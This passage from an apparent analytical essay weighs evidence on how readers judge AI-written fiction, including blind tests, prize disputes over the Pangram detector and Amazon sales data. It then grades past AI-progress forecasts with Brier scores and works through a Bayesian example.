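The writers strongly preferred the human passages. They chose the AI passages about 27% of the time on average, and ChatGPT's 19% of the time. The general readers preferred the AI passages, choosing them about 57% of the time, and ChatGPT's 62% of the time.

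Chakrabarty and his co-authors then took 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works, a process called fine-tuning. The writers now chose ChatGPT's passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The Brazilian magazine Revista Bula gives the percentages for ChatGPT alone, which are the fairest to compare because the researchers fine-tuned only ChatGPT.

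The paper's main results are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the general readers' judgments of quality after fine-tuning, the odds ratio is 5.42, which could suggest that they chose AI's passage five times as often as the human one. But the researchers divide the odds of choosing AI's passage by the odds of choosing the human passage, and readers had to choose one of the two. If *p* is the chance that a reader chooses AI's,

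odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

and a ratio of 5.42 corresponds to 70%. For the writers, the ratio is 1.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to a preference between 52% and 63%. The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI may therefore be very slight.

The change from 19% to 58% is still large, and the researchers have a plausible explanation. Before fine-tuning, the writers disliked the AI text's over-explained emotions and worn-out metaphors. They also tended to dislike passages more when Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, scored them as likelier to be AI-written. Pangram identified 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating text was $81 per author. If so little training removes the habits that annoy expert readers, those habits probably come from how companies train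 chatbots, not from a limit on what the models can do.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had AI compete against MFA writers imitating Margaret Atwood or Haruki Murakami, not against the novelists themselves. The writers earned $75 a passage. One said afterwards that she had been short of time and had treated the work as a paid job, although the researchers set no deadline. Another said that AI's humour and irony had surprised her, but pointed out that she had judged extracts, not a novel.

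The instructions also told both sides what should happen in each passage, so AI didn't need to have anything of its own to say. Readers' judgments of style and quality can also differ. For Kazuo Ishiguro, readers preferred AI's imitation 94% of the time for style but only 49% for quality.

Each fine-tuned model in the experiment wrote a single passage for its author, so nobody picked the best of many attempts, as people do in many demonstrations of AI writing.

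Chakrabarty and his co-authors also cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical even of the newspaper's audience. A 54% majority suggests rough equality more than a clear preference for the AI passages.

### News and blog posts

Tests of non-fiction are rarer. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated news articles written by AI and by people. They gave the AI articles higher marks for headlines (5.60 against 5.00) and for how fully they covered the subject (5.47 against 5.15), and slightly higher marks for readability. They saw no clear difference in factual accuracy or the use of sources. However, the students rated how accurate the articles seemed, so a fluent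 article with invented facts could score well.

*Man vs. machine*, an experiment in several countries, is closer to nostalgebraist's question because it uses blog posts. The researchers varied both who wrote a post about academic research and who readers thought had written it, which is a good way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers rated the posts on ten qualities of a good blog post. But each post started from a research finding that was already worth explaining, so its writer didn't have to find one, as the bloggers nostalgebraist had in mind do.

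### What a label changes

Sears and Weisberg's result for labels is common. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested 556 people and 13 AI models on passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and on versions by GPT-4. Both the people and the models judged passages more favourably when they thought, or the prompt indicated, that a person had written them. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* with the same finding, and adds that the bias seems very hard to overcome.

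Learning that AI wrote a story may change people's behaviour less than their ratings. *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* summarises an experiment with a single AI-written story. The researchers told one group that AI had written it and let the other group believe that a person had. The first group rated the story lower, but both groups spent the same amount of money and time on it. Participants had already started reading it, however, so the experiment can't show whether an AI label would have affected their decision to start.

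AI writing now does well when readers don't know who wrote it, at least for short fiction and general readers, but worse when it is labelled as AI. If it loses only because of the label, that doesn't rule out high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it matters to anyone trying to attract subscribers to an AI's newsletter.

### Two prizes and a detector

In 2026 two literary prizes had to decide whether AI had written a winning story. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries. Readers and five judges cut them to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). The literary magazine *Granta* published the five in May, and some readers thought the similes in one of them, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, sounded like a chatbot's.

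Ethan Mollick, who studies AI, ran Nazir's story through the AI detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-written. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that Pangram also flagged the winning stories by Sharon Aruparayil of India and John Edward DeMicoli of Malta. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude about Nazir's story, and it answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This is weak evidence, since Claude wasn't designed to detect AI text.

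Nazir denied using AI, The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports, and so did Aruparayil. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said all the winning writers had personally confirmed that they hadn't used AI. It doesn't run entries through AI detectors, partly because that would mean giving unpublished work to another company, according to Deccan Herald's *AI writing debate*.

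The foundation then reviewed the writers' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped files, and concluded that none of the writers had used AI. Scroll.in reported on 30 June that Nazir had won the overall prize (*Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

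A similar dispute followed in October over the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classified all of the winning story, "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, as AI-written except for some lines from another author's poem. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, quotes Kundizeza's denial. Kundizeza said that the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse, that writers can change their style and improve, and that AI is biased against people like him.

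The prize's trustees announced on 11 November that the award stands. According to The Caine Prize's *Press* page, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent forensic investigator examine the files. The author had made four Word documents between April and June 2025, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The trustees found no evidence of generative AI and consider the matter closed. From 2027, publishers and shortlisted writers will have to make a declaration about AI.

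### How far to trust the detector

The inquiries' findings conflict with Pangram's results, so it matters how often Pangram is wrong. The company claims 99% accuracy. If each human-written story had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the mistakes were independent, the chance of three or more false alarms among five such stories would be about one in 100,000. But the mistakes may not be independent. Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English, and a detector with that bias could easily misjudge several Commonwealth stories.

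Kejera also reports evidence against this explanation. Someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, and it flagged only Nazir's and two others. With five winners a year, about 70 earlier stories by writers from the same regions were not flagged. A detector that mistook Caribbean or African prose for AI's should have flagged some of them. However, *Granta* had published the earlier stories online, so Pangram's developers may have trained the detector on them as examples of human writing, which would explain why it classified them correctly.

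The experiment with the MFA writers also gives Pangram some support. Pangram never misclassified a human passage, but all the writers lived in the United States. It also missed 97% of the passages from fine-tuned models, so its failure to flag a text doesn't show that a person wrote it.

A detector like this is more useful for estimating how common AI writing is across thousands of books than for judging one author, because a few mistakes hardly change the overall percentage, but a single mistake could ruin a career. Publishers have used it for both purposes. Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* from bookshops after Pangram classified 78% of it as AI-written. Jerry Falade, a debut crime novelist who says he is innocent, lost a book deal worth more than $2 million when his agent couldn't verify how the manuscript had developed.

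Drafts are better evidence than a detector's score because they show how the text was written. They aren't proof, since a person could copy out a chatbot's story in stages, but neither inquiry reported any sign of this. If the official findings are right, the prizes are not evidence of how well AI can write fiction. If AI had written Nazir's story, expert judges would have preferred it to thousands of human entries, a far more impressive result than any of the experiments.

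Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, for very short fiction, allows entrants to use AI, so a writer who used it has no reason to hide the fact and can explain which parts the AI wrote. A winning entry there is better evidence of what people can write with AI than a disputed one elsewhere, though it doesn't show what AI can write alone.

### Novels that people buy

Sales are better evidence than experiments of what people choose to read. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained daily Amazon sales figures for 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, about 60% of them romances. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether AI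 had helped write it.

These AI-heavy books made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales around their release. On average, they sold a little over half as many copies as books with no AI text and were less than half as likely to reach the top 5% of sellers. But their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 within a year of its release.

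Thousands of people pay for novels that AI has at least partly written. This is the strongest evidence yet that readers want them, but it is limited because people buy a book before reading it. Revenue grew about ninefold over the period, partly because the number of titles with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold. Chakrabarty and his co-authors think some pen names may have built up a loyal following, which would be evidence that readers come back for more, but they have no data on this. They also cite an earlier study of book previews, which found that books with AI text had lower ratings and weaker sales.

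The researchers also measured how much of each book consisted of rare expressions, defined as phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. These phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the best-selling AI-heavy books and 37.2% in best-selling self-published books with no AI text, but only 19.1% in literary award winners. By this measure, the AI-heavy books are much closer to the popular fiction they compete with than to prize-winning novels. The result doesn't show that anyone copied a particular book.

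Coral Hart, the pen name of a South African novelist, is unusually open about using AI. *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* reports her claim to have sold over a million copies since February 2025 and earned more than $1 million in 2026, figures that nobody has independently verified. One of her novels reached Amazon's top 100. She decides the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and says the first drafts "aren't good". AI models then edit them over several rounds, and a human proofreader removes whatever still sounds like AI and rewrites some passages. The New York Times reported earlier in the year that she published under 21 names, so many of her readers may not know they are reading AI's prose.

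Some buyers suspect that AI wrote the books they bought. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers of technical and trade non-fiction raise the question. Suspicion doesn't always stop people from buying. In September an anonymous account claimed that AI had written Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. Orélien denies this, and his publisher, Grasset, supports him. Weekly sales in France then rose from 12,506 to 18,254, making it the country's best-selling novel, according to 1news.az's *Novel by writer accused of using AI tops sales*. The Goncourt academy removed the novel from its prize list, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть на главной полке*. Some critics said they bought it only to find out whether the accusation was true, so the sales may reflect curiosity as well as enjoyment.

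AI Impacts' respondents forecast in 2023 that AI would be able to write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list by about 2030. No author on that list appears to have said that AI wrote the book. An undisclosed AI-written book could already be there, since nobody has a reliable way to tell, according to Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, an Arabic column on AI and best-seller lists. The book that sold 80,431 copies averaged about 1,500 a week over its first year, though sales usually peak soon after release. Those sales seem close enough to best-seller level that the 2030 forecast looks cautious, at least if human help is allowed.

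Newsletters would be a better test than novels of whether readers value AI essays, because people subscribe to read more by the same writer. Substack has introduced a tool that uses Pangram to let readers check whether a post looks AI-written. Such a tool could be used to measure how many subscribers stay with a writer whose posts are mostly written by AI, though it would miss text from fine-tuned models and could wrongly flag some writers' work. LessWrong would be a poor place for the same test as long as its moderators remove most AI posts.

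### The evidence on the four tests

The table sorts the main results by the kind of test they provide.

| Evidence | Kind of test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears and Weisberg's guessing experiments | Indistinguishable | 39.4% and 52% identified the human story | Five-minute stories and an old model |
| Sears and Weisberg's ratings | Blind preference, because labels were random | ChatGPT's stories rated higher | Only six stories |
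| Lawrence's fantasy stories | Indistinguishable and blind preference | Three of eight identified; AI's rated higher | Eight short pieces on one subject |
| Imitations of famous authors | Blind preference | After fine-tuning, 58% of experts' choices and 70% of general readers' went to AI | 450 words, with the content supplied |
| New York Times quiz | Blind preference | 54% preferred AI's passages | Readers chose to take part |
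| Experiments with labels | Labelled preference | Lower ratings when readers think AI wrote the text | Possibly little effect on time or money spent |
| Self-published novels on Amazon | Close to unprompted reading, but undisclosed | About 20% of sales by mid-2026 | Unknown amount of human writing and editing |
| Coral Hart's novels | Close to unprompted reading | Over a million copies, by her own account | Human plans and final edits; figures unverified |

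Short texts probably make AI writing look better than it is, because readers don't have time to notice its habits. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, and 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes the traits that made them detectable. The stories explain their themes too much and have tidy, single-thread plots, and ChatGPT's contain too many dream sequences. If a model put a dream in every third story, someone who read one story wouldn't mind, but someone who read ten would come across about three dreams. A novel of 100,000 words is about 220 times as long as the passages the MFA writers judged, and none of these experiments tests whether AI could keep a text that long coherent.

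If the age of the models biases the results, it does so in the other direction. Hart says models could write only a paragraph at a time when she began and can now draft a whole novel in one go. This suggests that current models would do better on longer work than the ones in the experiments. But a newer model isn't always a better writer, as GPT-5.2 showed.

Choosing among many drafts can make a weak writer look strong. If one draft in 50 were excellent, a person who generated 100 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one, but would still have to recognise it. On Amazon, buyers do some of the selecting, since producers can publish dozens of novels a year and see from sales which ones people like. One success among hundreds would be enough to fulfil a forecast that AI will be able to write a best-seller, but not enough for Amodei's powerful AI, because an editor who commissions a novel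 expects that novel to be good.

Human help matters most for essays, because an essayist's readers depend on the writer to choose a subject and notice something about it. None of these tests required AI to do that. In the experiments with stories, people set the themes, and the imitators had a description of everything that should happen in the passage. Hart plans her books before a model writes them. The journalism students read about events, and the blog readers read about other people's research.

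## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

AI Impacts' respondents were probably too cautious about when AI would write best-selling fiction, but one forecast is poor evidence about forecasters in general. A fair check needs many forecasts with known outcomes, including those that most people have forgotten.

### Scoring a probability

The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is

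score = (p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the event happens, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.49. Answering 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best score, on average, by giving their honest opinion. If a forecaster thinks the chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is

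q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The leftover term, q(1 − q), depends on how unpredictable the event is, and no amount of skill removes it. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about real events, superforecasters averaged 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

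Nobody can score the main forecasts of human-level AI yet, because nearly all their dates are in the future. Waiting a year or two won't help much. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. But a forecast that HLMI is impossible will score 0, and will keep doing so every year until HLMI arrives.

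Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is almost due, but it came without a probability or a precise test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a sharper definition and the author's own estimate of about 6%. If powerful AI under that definition doesn't appear in time, the author's Brier score will be 0.004 (lower is better), while someone who took Anthropic's "will" to mean 90% will score 0.81. The author credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions, which people could score now.

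### A tournament from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions have since become known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

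| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

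The superforecasters were almost certain that AI would not win an olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025. Their Brier score for that question is 0.95, and the specialists' is 0.84.

The other three rows need a different standard because the institute could choose which score to ask about only after it knew the result. A good forecaster is surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress, so if the percentages are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, a good forecaster's should average about 50%. Over the four rows, the superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%. These low averages are closer to one large mistake than to four, since all the results depended on how fast language models improved.

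The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So general pessimism about technology can't explain their mistakes about AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

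Forecasters in earlier contests also underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid forecasters to predict benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that results on MATH fell at the far end of what they had thought possible. Metaculus's crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities best matched how often things happened. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, even in the second year, when the machine-learning researchers had improved.

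### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest began a survey asking people to predict AI results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and many had probably found the survey through AI Digest's posts and newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
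|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
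| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. However, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered later had much less progress left to predict on that benchmark.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. Many respondents had doubted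 that AI could give people with little training useful help with such weapons.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion that relied on a months-old figure for OpenAI. The correct starting point was about $6.4 billion. But respondents who explained their reasoning often expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times, so those estimates would have been too low even from the correct starting point.

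Ajeya Cotra, who came third, made the same kind of mistakes, but they were more pronounced. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Most people would expect the reverse from someone who worries about AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, became known as a forecaster through a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right and lists the exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that didn't come. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Many people also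 wrote about AI's future in 2021, so it was likely that one of them would look prophetic.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade than a list of probabilities because it is a single story with dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP episode 50 (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

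In early 2026 the authors compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace. The scenario had an AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one.

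Overall, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but the group trusts that figure less because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. The items differed a great deal:

- SWE-bench Verified was slow. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%.
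- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon was either on schedule or at two-thirds speed, depending on whether the comparison uses the authors' model or the chart they published, which contained an error.
- AI's contribution to the speed of software research was far behind, at 17% of the predicted pace. One of the authors explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

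At 65% of the scenario's pace, the explosive progress it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts actual progress by October 2026 at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

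Using METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on the measure where it had lagged furthest behind. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

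A forecaster who moves a long-range date by a year or more after one report was either badly wrong before or is overreacting now. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and he and his co-authors now all expect one in 2027. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up was only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so Greenblatt would have been right if the speed-up was 1.3.

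### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has existed only since 2025, but some of its forecasts have already proved too low. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long the 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast.

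The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The best models METR has tested now have a 50% horizon of about a 40-hour work week. If their 80% horizon is still around a quarter of that, it is about ten hours, and all three forecasts were too late. But Kinniment and colleagues used a revised set of tasks in November, which could explain part of the rise.

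Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. He was more optimistic than most panelists but still underestimated progress by a wide margin. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

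Months before Todd's FrontierMath forecast, AI Digest's respondents answered a similar question and correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had more recent evidence but expected a lower score by the end of 2026. This favours the younger, more AI-focused crowd over the invited experts, at least for benchmarks.

The panel also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

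### Single tasks from the AI Impacts survey

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 predicted when AI would be able to do individual tasks, and some of those dates are now close. The table compares the median dates with the evidence available at the end of 2026. The survey asked when tasks would be feasible, so a task can count even if nobody has done it.

| Task | Median date | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
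|---|---|---|---|
| History essay that earns high grades | By 2028 | GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6 on graduate-entrance essays in 2023, and models have improved since | Probably early |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | AI beat the expert standard on RE-Bench, which includes this kind of task, in 2025 | Early |
| Website that handles payments | By 2028 | No direct test, but AI writes most new code at Anthropic | Probably early |
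| Song that passes for a star's | By 2028 | Needs a blind test with experienced listeners | Open |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | By 2030 | Needs a timed comparison with employees | Open |
| Best-selling fiction | About 2030 | Books with AI text sell nearly enough, with unknown human help | Open, probably early |
| Work out a virtual world's equations | 2035 | AI learns the rules of unfamiliar games about as well as people do | Probably early |
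| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2035 | Agents do the engineering, but specialists rejected two original studies | Open |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's help | About 24 years early |

The mathematics forecast has the largest error. Todd points out that respondents in the December 2024 round put that date even later, at about 2054. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which will score 0.86 if the proofs hold up. In September 2026, OpenAI also announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, but no one has formally verified it. The Riemann result that Mowshowitz reported is better evidence because a computer has checked the proof.

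No row has the verdict "late" because a task can't be counted as late until its date has passed, and all these dates are around 2028 or later. Early arrivals can be counted at once, so a check in 2026 can find only the forecasts that were too cautious. Other forecasts may prove too optimistic, and laundry, for example, could still miss its date by a decade.

Earlier rounds suggest that it could happen, because respondents in 2022 and 2023 evidently thought the 2016 respondents had expected most tasks too soon.

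### Do the errors run one way?

Most forecasters, including those in Steinhardt's contests and on the expert panel, have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, and he predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect another two points next time.

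Forecasters can correct both mistakes. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected them at the end of 2025, and the AI Digest group's forecasts for that year were already about right. A forecaster who now adds a large correction to every benchmark prediction because experts were wrong in 2022 may overshoot, as several people did on SWE-bench Verified.

Almost every forecast underestimated AI revenue and workplace use, including *AI 2027*. Its scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. These results don't fit the common view that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks but overestimate practical use. Epoch's analysis quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of that view, that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines and useful at the rate predicted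 by people with long ones.

Forecasters have predicted too early that AI would do whole jobs without people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counts five famous public predictions as settled. The one that came true was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site records the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI companies' leaders are right.

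Some of those predictions were wrong mainly about timing. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code, though that is one company and people still direct most of the work. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever an AI company's chief executive expects in six months will happen in six to 18 months.

Naam's figures for time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google suggest the same conclusion, even after allowing for differences in how people measured the tasks, and so does METR's report on Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

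AI revenue can grow very fast while jobs stay much the same, because customers pay for AI that helps workers as well as for AI that replaces them. A company may pay for an expensive subscription that lets a programmer finish six hours of work in two, and she still has her job. So the forecasts that erred in opposite directions were about different things, with some underestimating how much AI would help people and others overestimating how soon it would work without help. Most definitions of human-level AI concern the ability to work without help.

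Forecasters have also overestimated society's response to AI. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was about a third of what AI Digest's respondents expected. But according to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### Does accuracy on the parts show who is right about the whole?

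In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. These results therefore give no reason to trust the earlier dates more.

Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their results did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The project adds that, because respondents were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading is that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date. That reading is naive because some respondents with much later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well.

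The 2022 tournament had a similar result. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

One explanation is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how close a high benchmark score brings AI to doing the job, which benchmark scores can't settle.

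Questions on which two forecasters give similar probabilities provide little evidence about which of them is right. Suppose one forecaster says 55% to each of a series of independent questions, another says 50%, and the first forecaster's probabilities are correct. It would typically take about 600 questions to make the first forecaster 20 times as likely as the second to be right. If they had said 70% and 20%, about five questions would be enough.

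Forecasts are best tested on questions where people who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late give very different answers. The two groups mostly don't differ that much about benchmarks, so a better question is how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and his colleagues expected a large speed-up sooner than most. If METR's finding holds up, it supports their general view but is evidence against their specific numbers.

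The 2022 tournament has one such question still open, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the odds in favour of the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold. If he doesn't, those odds will fall by less than a tenth, which by itself would be almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.

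## What should we conclude when an implied capability is late, or early?

A missing capability counts against a forecast only if it should have appeared by now. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving within two years. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can already write essays that readers value if human-level AI will arrive in that time, and a 40% chance if it won't. Then she learns that AI can't write such essays.

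Imagine 100 cases like this one. Human-level AI is less than two years away in 30 of them, and the essays are missing in 6 of those 30. It is further away in the other 70, and the essays are missing in 42 of those. So the essays are missing in 48 cases, and human-level AI is close in only 6 of the 48:

P(soon | no essays) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5%

If she had learned that AI could write the essays, her 30% would have risen to 46%.

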